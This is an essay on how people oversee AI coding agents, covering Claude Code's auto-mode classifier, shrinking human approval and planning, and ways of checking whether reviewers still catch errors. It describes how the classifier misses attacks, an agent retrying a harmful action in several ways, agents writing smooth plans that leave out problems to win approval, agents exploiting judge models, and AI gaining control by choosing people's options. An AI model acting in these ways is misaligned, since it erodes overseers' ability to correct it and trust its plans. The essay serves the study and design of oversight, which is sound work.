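In August, auto mode became the default in Claude Code on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and in October Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had read every permission prompt lose the chance to do so, although Claude may still ask for permission after the classifier blocks an action, and manual approval returns if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow-rules, so a user who had allowed every Python script gains a check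 on those scripts.

The new default also moves some directing from users to Anthropic, which decides what the classifier should treat as dangerous. Users can add their own prohibitions, but anyone who keeps the default settings works within the limits Anthropic set.

### Erosion or another kind of supervision?

Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee Claude. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions with experience fits this account.

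The number of prompts that auto-approve removes determines whether people object less often overall. Suppose each turn without auto-approve brings three prompts and people refuse 3% of them, as Claude Code users did in August. People would then refuse something in about 9% of those turns. When auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, the share of all turns with a refusal would fall by about two percentage points while interruptions rise by four, so people would object more often than before. With ten prompts a turn, refusals would fall by about five points, and people would object slightly less often. Claude takes around ten actions a turn, but many of them, such as reading a file, don't need a prompt, so Anthropic's account is plausible on this rough count.

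Users also have to object to the right things. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions gave Claude missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. These reasons don't show how often an experienced user would stop a harmful action.

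Developers who give agents more autonomy do not seem to compensate by supervising them more carefully in other ways. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and compared the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities with how they approved seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 comparisons, developers who gave more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. They were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. Of all respondents, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but only 20% kept logs of its actions or audited them.

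The 65 respondents whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than the other respondents for six of the seven types of action, so low stakes may not explain why some developers give agents more freedom. These are all self-reports from a single moment, so they can't show whether anyone had become less careful.

People can be less involved without erosion, meaning a loss of real influence over what an agent does. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If Claude did what they wanted and they could still have redirected it, they lost little influence by stepping in less. Similarly, Claude Code users who had been approving commands by reflex lost little influence when a classifier took over.

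### Is it harder to remove the human who directs?

The central argument for expecting directing to last longer than approving is that an agent can work without approval but not without goals. Tiredness, deadlines and competition push people to drop any step the work doesn't require. An owner who switches off permission prompts sees the job finish sooner. If she stops giving the agent goals, it has nothing to do, and she notices at once.

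The argument is sound, but it covers only part of directing. A person who directs an agent can set a goal, divide up the job and fix limits, but the agent needs only the goal. An agent told only to "move our customers to the new system" will divide up the job itself and run without limits.

The agent also doesn't need a new goal for every job. If the owner of our small firm writes "keep our customer records in order" and schedules the agent to run every night, it can find work for years. It might merge duplicates in January, delete inactive customers in March and move everything to a cheaper database in June. The owner did direct it, but only once, and she may never have imagined a change of database. The agent could also get its goals from another agent, with a person's instruction several steps earlier.

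Instructions can become more general as agents improve, because people no longer have to explain how to do the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers, setting the goal but leaving the method to Claude. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two or three days.

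### Directors who approve the agent's plan

An agent can also take over some of the planning while a person still appears to direct. Suppose the owner writes the four parts of her first database move herself. For the next move, the agent drafts the parts and she adds a trial run. Later the agent proposes a plan for moving the supplier records too, and she agrees. She still decides what the agent works on, but if directing means writing the options, she has gone from directing to approving.

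The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model attributed the decisions in each session to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

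The 70% is an average over seven months, so it doesn't show whether people's share is falling. It may also overstate how much they direct. When Claude stops a turn itself, it most often does so to offer a choice between approaches it has proposed (35% of these stops). A user who picks one has made a planning decision from options that Claude wrote.

There is some evidence of change over time. In a study of its own engineers, Anthropic found that designing and planning code had grown from 1% to 10% of their Claude Code use. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) first examines how four prominent developers described their work with agents in 2025. It then reports a survey from August and September 2026 that asked 171 agent users who should do each of 19 tasks. The table groups the answers for five of those tasks.

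| Task | Mainly or only the human | Both about equally | Mainly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Developing and criticising ideas in a plan | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Judging which information matters | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Splitting work into pieces a human can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Judging that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |

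The four developers had kept both splitting the work and judging which information matters for themselves. By 2026, survey respondents on average thought developers and agents should share these tasks. This compares four experts' writings with a survey of other people, and 63% of the respondents who gave a country worked in Germany. Respondents also said who should do each task, not who does it. Still, it is notable that so many developers would let the agent decide how to split the work, because the right split makes an agent's shortcuts visible.

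The table is also evidence against a simple contrast between directing and approving, because developers want to keep final approval as firmly as they want to keep setting the goal. Almost all of them agree that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes, which gives them a reason to keep final approval even though the software could run without it. Human involvement seems to be shrinking mostly in the steps between setting the goal and giving final approval.

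Wu and colleagues found that 34% of developers gave agents high autonomy in planning, the lowest share for any activity, compared with 53% in testing. But developers who gave agents more autonomy in planning also more often approved actions without close review, for all seven types of action. Some of them may therefore do little directing or checking.

An AI research project that Anthropic published in April 2026 is a more extreme case. Claude-powered agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and how to score the answers, and the agents designed every experiment. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best possible performance in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, although their solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale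 models.

Anthropic has also tested whether models can choose a research direction. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would do next at each point. Another model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the human's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. This shows that models are improving at a kind of decision that has so far kept researchers involved, but not that they choose better in general, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly.

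Agents can also help people direct. Some developers in Park and colleagues' study had an agent interview them for missing details before it drafted a plan, and others asked several agents for plans and used the disagreements to find gaps. An owner who answers an open question still supplies the options, but the agent chooses what to ask. If it asks her about date formats but not about shared email addresses, she may never think of the father and daughter whose records it is about to merge.

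### Losing the skill that both forms need

An approver has to recognise a bad merge, and a director has to know that merges can go wrong before she can forbid them. Both could lose this knowledge if agents do all the work. In 1983, Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which an operator gets less practice as the machine does more, so she is least prepared when she most needs to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents in their position paper and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

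Their conclusion is partly conjecture. They cite studies that link sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking, early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, and users' reports that they struggle to stay engaged. This evidence makes skill loss plausible, but it doesn't directly show that people who oversee agents for a year get worse at catching errors.

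There is better evidence that directing an agent takes skill. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise at the task. There was hard evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These figures compare work of similar kind and value. However, the model rated users from the session transcripts, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert.

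Knowledge of the subject mattered more than knowledge of programming. When people produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups had a success rate within seven percentage points of software workers'. This is encouraging for directing, because an accountant who tells an agent which totals have to match is still using her knowledge of accounting, while someone who clicks yes to a command may not be using any subject knowledge.

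Someone who only states goals may lose touch with how the work gets done, and a newcomer may never learn it. One Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* hadn't written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues add that firms may stop training people for a task once they expect AI to take it over, even if AI can't do it yet.

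Some developers are taking precautions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Ververs and colleagues found that 58% of the agent users they surveyed worried about becoming too reliant on AI tools. Heavier and lighter users were similarly worried.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as the plan unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their reply explains why agents are harder to oversee, but leaves open whether people would get better at it with practice.

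### Training on careless approvals

Careless approval could also change the agents. Companies commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often evaluate agents partly by whether users accept the work. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it, in which tired people approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, those approvals count as success in training, and the next agent produces more such plans, which people check even less carefully.

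Suppose an agent can write either of two plans for moving the customer records. In the candid plan, the agent warns that 30 records share an email address and asks what to do about them. In the smooth plan, it leaves this out. Attentive people approve the candid plan 90% of the time and the smooth one 40% of the time. Tired people approve the smooth plan 98% of the time and the candid one 80% of the time, because the candid plan includes a question they have to answer.

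With these invented numbers, the smooth plan earns more approvals once about three-quarters of the reviewers are tired. If tired reviewers approved both plans equally often, their answers would only add noise, and training would still favour the candid plan. The loop therefore depends on tired reviewers preferring the smooth plan, not just on how often they approve plans.

Parts of the loop have some support from research, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. But the whole loop is still a conjecture, and it depends on companies rewarding agents for approvals that nobody has checked. Some Claude users let Anthropic train on their sessions, but this doesn't show that a click on a permission prompt counts as a reward. Companies are also turning to feedback from AI models, which Mitchell and colleagues think makes human feedback an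 even less reliable corrective. The shift might also weaken the loop, since fewer careless human approvals would reach the training data.

Directing protects only partly. An owner who writes her own plans gives the agent fewer approvals to learn from, but she still accepts or rejects the finished work. An agent trained to win acceptance could also get better at suggesting plans and next tasks she will readily accept, which would speed up her move from directing to approving.

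### When nobody needs the human

The claim that an agent needs a person to give it a goal resembles a larger argument about society. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they can't run without human work. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them represented, but that reason weakens if the state is funded by taxes on AI profits instead.

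People can lose influence in this way without any AI seizing power. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and the winners can use their money to push politics and culture towards further automation. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become permanent.

If they are right, people who direct agents will keep their place only until a machine can do it better or more cheaply. Approving every action is already at a disadvantage. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, developers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although the most productive developers may have adopted it first. Directing is in a better position because users who know their subject get better results from the agent, so a firm gains by keeping people who direct well. This is a stronger reason to expect directing to last than the agent's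 need for a goal. But it holds only while human judgement improves the results, and the research comparison suggests that this advantage is narrowing.

The argument about society is a forecast that records of coding sessions cannot test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. If progress stalled while people were still better than AI at some of the planning, firms would have a reason to keep them.

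Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, want to make this kind of loss measurable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to track who belongs to the coalitions that can settle a question. For example, in a five-person committee that decides by majority, any of ten groups of three can carry a vote. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of those groups consists entirely of people, and if they take three, none does.

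In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux writes that people can lose control when AI replaces them in a decision, joins them in making it, or chooses the options they see. He calls the last agenda control and considers it the most subtle, since people never learn about the options the AI left out. If an AI cut forty suppliers down to three before the committee voted, all five voters could still be human, and a count of coalitions would show no change. The owner who approves her agent's plans also sees only the options the AI chose.

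Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles, though override rates are as ambiguous as approval rates. The trend matters more than any single figure. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of about 250,000 conversations with Claude, but this doesn't show whether that share is growing.

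RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making. To detect agenda control, an audit would need to record who first proposed the option that people chose. Anthropic's method of attributing planning decisions nearly does this. If researchers repeated it every month and credited Claude with proposals that users merely accepted, it could show whether people were still directing.

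Boudreaux warns that lost control may be hard to recover, because the AI systems in charge would have to hand it back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected decisions would be expensive. The owner of our firm faces a much smaller version of this problem. She can switch her permission prompts back on in seconds, but if nobody at the firm remembers how the customer records fit together, she will have to learn that before she can tell which commands to refuse.

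## How can directing and approving be combined?

Directing fails when the owner doesn't foresee a problem, and approving fails when she stops reading the requests. In a combined design, the owner sets the goal and limits, software handles the routine checks, and only a few decisions come back to her.

### AI review with a person in reserve

Auto mode in Claude Code combines fixed rules, an AI reviewer and a person. The user supplies the task and can add rules. When Claude proposes an action, Claude Code first looks for a matching rule, which may deny the action, allow it or require the user's approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, if no rule applies, Claude can generally read files and edit those in the project folder without further checks. Most other actions, including commands that change something and requests to outside services, go to the AI reviewer.

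The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. When Anthropic introduced it in March, the first stage gave a quick yes or no and leaned towards blocking, so it wrongly flagged 8.5% of employees' ordinary actions. The second stage reasoned through the flagged actions and cut wrongful blocks to 0.4%, but the share of real overreach that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations so that Claude can't use them to get a bad action approved. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, which may hide an attacker's instructions. But if a user says "cancel my job" and Claude tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine without this information whether Claude looked up that ID or invented it.

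When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user gets a prompt, and auto mode resumes once she approves the action.

The person overseeing an agent may be asked too late. Suppose the agent tries to do the same harmful thing in three different ways, and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each attempt. If the misses are independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one attempt gets through before a third block can trigger a prompt. Real misses are probably related, since a classifier that recognises a danger once will often recognise it again. There may also be nobody to ask, as in unattended runs. Anthropic used to stop these when they reached the limit on blocks, but Claude now keeps working without the blocked action.

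Users can make some limits firmer than others. Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode distinguishes hard prohibitions, which apply whatever the user says, from soft ones, which the user can lift by naming the exact action. For example, a user can authorise Claude to overwrite a project's history by saying "force-push this branch", but "clean up the repo" is too general. Auto mode's classifier still has to recognise that a hard prohibition applies. Deny rules in the permission settings don't depend on the classifier because, according to Anthropic, Claude Code enforces them itself.

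Auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did, but it still misses some. The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Ji and colleagues attribute many of the misses in their own test to file edits, which skip the classifier. Anthropic lets these edits through because developers can review and reverse them later, but this only helps if someone reviews them.

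Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. An owner who wants Claude to ask what counts as a duplicate customer should therefore say so in her instructions.

### Asking only about what is hard to undo

Under risk-based approval, the kind of action determines whether a person has to approve it, as in the UT Austin lecture's scheme. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a similar division in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, with one reviewer for low-risk changes and stricter requirements for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The reviewer sees the proposed action, its possible consequences and the data behind it. If nobody answers in time, the software normally blocks the action.

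AWS wants the final decision about which actions are risky to be based on fixed rules, because hostile text could lead a language model to classify a dangerous request as harmless. Fixed rules are more predictable than a model but cruder.

Asking a reviewer about fewer actions saves her attention and makes dangerous requests a larger share of those that remain. The reviewer in the signal-detection example considers a miss ten times as bad as a wrong refusal. If one request in 100 is dangerous, her best policy catches 44% of the dangerous ones. If the software sends her only a group in which one request in ten is dangerous, her best policy catches about 85% of the dangerous requests in that group, but also refuses 17% of the safe ones. The gain depends on how well the rules sort requests, because she never sees a dangerous action that they classify as routine.

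*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends similar sorting and a cap on the number of requests each reviewer handles. When requests exceed the cap, the organisation would slow the system down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. These recommendations are not based on a trial.

An owner can also make some actions easier to undo. Merging two customer records is risky if the agent overwrites the originals, but much less risky if it works on a copy. A backup she has tested may therefore spare her dozens of approvals.

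### Reviewing a batch or stopping partway

In batch review, the agent finishes a unit of work and shows the person all the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because the person can judge related actions as a group. According to Anthropic, Nuro, a firm that develops technology for carmakers, runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and the finished code changes are ready for review by morning. This account of a customer's experience doesn't show how many errors the reviewers catch.

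Batch review suits work that nobody outside the project has relied on yet, since it comes too late to recall a sent email. A reviewer can also miss one bad change in a long batch, and the agent's summary may leave it out, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking such summaries against the raw log of actions. For the database move, ordinary software could list every pair of records that the agent merged.

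At a checkpoint, the person checks the agent's work before the batch is finished. *When Should Users Check?* bases its method for placing checkpoints on how eight people dealt with agents' mistakes. They usually noticed a wrong result, read the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The method chooses the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time for this process.

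A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose each step is right with probability p, and one error spoils every later step. If the person checks after n steps, the agent can expect to redo

n − (p + p² + … + pⁿ)

of them, ignoring any new errors during the repair. The researchers assumed that each of the 12 steps in an image-editing job had a 91% chance of being right. With one check at the end, the agent redoes about 5.1 steps on average. With another check halfway, it redoes about 3.3. If each step were right 99.9% of the time, the extra check would save less than a twentieth of a step, so the case for interrupting a very reliable agent has to rest on preventing harm.

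In the researchers' experiment, people with checkpoints finished 13.5% faster overall. Nearly all the benefit came from early errors, where they saved about 29% of their time. They saved about 2% when the error came in the middle, and took 4.5% longer when it came late.

The experiment used a simulated agent that made a mistake in six of each person's seven trials, so people had good reason to look closely. It compared the checkpoints only with a single check at the end, so it can't show that the method beats evenly spaced checkpoints. It also measured time but not harm. For the database move, the experiment suggests checking the export first, because every later part depends on it.

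### Narrow rules with exceptions

Most of the standing rules in Yan's experiment were "ask" rules, which postpone the decision. Narrower rules might let people decide more in advance. AWS recommends tying each standing permission to a specific command, setting or resource, and making it easy to revoke. It advises against approving a whole class of actions in advance.

According to Anthropic, a narrow allow rule in Claude Code can't make an exception to a broad deny rule, because the program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. If the owner denies all deletion and then allows the agent to delete temporary files, the agent still can't delete them. She would instead have to deny only the deletion of the customer table.

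Narrow rules can also miss an action when the command is written differently. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for commands that begin with `git push` doesn't catch a push with an option placed between those two words. The auto mode classifier can apply rules and exceptions written in ordinary language, but it may make mistakes. The owner could use database permissions for the few limits that matter most and leave the rest to the classifier. Yan tested only broad categories, so the experiment can't show how much protection would improve with narrower rules.

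### Committing to a view first

A person who sees the agent's plan first may never think of a better one. She can guard against this by writing down her own view before reading it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion.

In one experiment, 199 people saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to decide first and could then change their answer, others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others had to click to see it. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

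| | Suggestion shown at once | Designs meant to make people think | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's mistake | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The three designs didn't differ reliably from one another, so the improvement can't be credited specifically to deciding first. When the AI was wrong, people still did worse with any of the designs than with no AI.

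Across all the questions, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with these designs and 56% when they saw the suggestion immediately. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that people did about five percentage points worse with the designs when the AI was right. They may have rejected some good advice, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

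If those figures held elsewhere, making people think would raise the number of correct answers only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If accepting a mistake were ten times as bad as rejecting good advice, making people think would be worthwhile once the AI was wrong about 3% of the time. That is a reason to use it for a few important decisions, such as whether to accept a plan, rather than for every command.

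A person who approves plans can also do some directing by writing down her own view before she reads the agent's. If the owner notes "trial run, then compare balances" before she opens the agent's plan, she has supplied an option herself and can see at once whether the agent left it out.

### The database move with one approval

Our owner could combine these designs for her next database move. She would direct the agent at the start, change the plan where needed, and approve only the final switch.

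| Stage | What the owner supplies | What software checks | What comes back to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | The goal, the four parts, the ban on deletion, and a note of what could go wrong | The agent's login can't delete the old data or switch the firm over | Nothing yet |
| Planning | Changes to the draft, such as how to treat shared email addresses | The agent can't edit anything before she accepts the plan | The draft plan |
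| Export and trial copy | Nothing, unless a check fails | A classifier reviews commands, and a script compares the number of records and the total owed | Mismatches and repeated blocks |
| Final switch | One approval | The data still match what she reviewed | The comparison, a list of merged records, and a way to go back |

Claude Code already supports much of this. In its plan mode, Claude normally researches the job and proposes a plan without changing the source files. The user can send the plan back, edit it in a text editor, or approve it and choose whether she or auto mode will check the later edits. Auto mode also blocks changes to live databases by default, so a general instruction to move the customers shouldn't authorise the switch. The login in the table makes that limit firmer, because the owner has to make the switch with her own account.

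She now has three chances to keep separate records for the father and daughter who share an email address. She might think of the problem while writing her note, notice it when she reads the plan's definition of a duplicate, or see the two names on the list of merged records. If the agent merged forty pairs, she would have only forty lines to read. The script would catch balances that came out a hundred times too large.

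Other errors could still get through. The script might not compare the field that records which customers have opted out of advertising, and the owner might not think to check it either. Keeping the old database lets her repair such a mistake, but new orders will exist only in the new one, so going back gets harder every day. She should therefore check a sample of customers soon after the switch. Before relying on the script, she should also run it on a copy with a deliberate error and make sure it reports the error.

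### Is anyone still checking?

An organisation that sets up a careful process may find a year later that its reviewers approve everything. The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many they catch. Reid and colleagues suggest using invented failures, outputs already known to be bad, and replays of near misses. For past cases, they suggest having people first judge each one with plenty of time, then checking whether reviewers reach the same answer under their normal workload.

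A few planted errors are too few to measure one person's catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 8 out of 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere between 44% and 97%, while catching 80 out of 100 narrows the range to 71–87%. But planting many errors tends to make people more alert than they are in ordinary work, because danger becomes more common. An organisation can instead plant a few errors for each person and pool the results across a team, much as Anthropic did when it showed each tester one dangerous command.

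Software can collect other measures during normal work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend longer on complicated requests than on simple ones. If a reviewer spends four seconds on every request, whether it lists a folder or rewrites the payroll system, she probably isn't reading the difficult ones. A long review time is less informative, because she may have left the request open while doing something else.

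An organisation can see when people need a break by comparing how often the same people refuse requests early and late in a session. But refusals may also fall because the agent has improved or the later actions are easier. Planting errors among the requests helps to separate these explanations. If people refuse fewer real requests but still catch the planted errors, the agent has probably improved. If they catch fewer planted errors too, they have probably stopped checking the requests.

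The share of an agent's plans that people change is a rough measure of how much they still direct. It should count changes that add, remove or reorder steps, but not corrections to wording. Because people sometimes make a good plan worse, an organisation should also compare the results of changed and unchanged plans. A low share is reassuring only if people still change plans that contain mistakes planted as a test.

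Reid and colleagues add a test of understanding, in which the organisation picks a finished job and asks the reviewer to explain what happened, why, and where she could have intervened. They also suggest having people make some decisions without AI, so that reviewers keep the skill they need to judge the agent's work.

### Surveillance, gaming and friction

These measures record how people work, minute by minute. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. A reviewer who fears this has a reason to hide her tiredness instead of asking for a break. Publishing only team results would reduce the risk, but it would also make it harder for the organisation to notice when one person needs help.

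Reviewers may also try to improve their scores instead of their oversight. If managers reward long reviews, reviewers can leave requests open, and if managers want more refusals, reviewers can refuse harmless requests. Cigna's monthly scorecard shows what can happen when an organisation measures speed. Tests with planted errors are harder to game, but reviewers may learn to recognise the errors or catch them by refusing everything, so a fair score must count wrong refusals as well as missed errors.

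Users may dislike the extra work. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people rated the designs that made them think as more complex, and participants who did best when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. But in the checkpoint experiment, 77% of participants disagreed that stopping partway disrupted their work. The checkpoints usually saved them time, which may explain the difference. Extra steps that protect someone else or prevent a rare disaster don't save the user time, so she may turn them off. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were bypassing permission checks entirely.

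### When the reviewing model makes the same mistakes

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it may share the agent's errors. If the agent merges customer records because it assumes that one email address means one customer, a similar model may miss the error. Reid and colleagues warn that models used as judges can make related errors or defer too readily to the work they are judging. If a company also trains the agent on the judge's scores, the agent may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

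By default, auto mode uses one Claude model to check another. Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier stops the agent from persuading it, but doesn't remove assumptions the two models share. Reviewers from different developers may share fewer assumptions, though they could still have learned some of the same ones from similar training data.

An organisation can give the same planted errors to the agent's reviewing model and to people, and count how many both miss. It could also ask the agent beforehand whether each planted action is acceptable. If most of the bad actions that the reviewing model approves are ones the agent also rated acceptable, a second model of the same kind will add little protection, and those actions need a fixed limit or review by a person who knows the subject.
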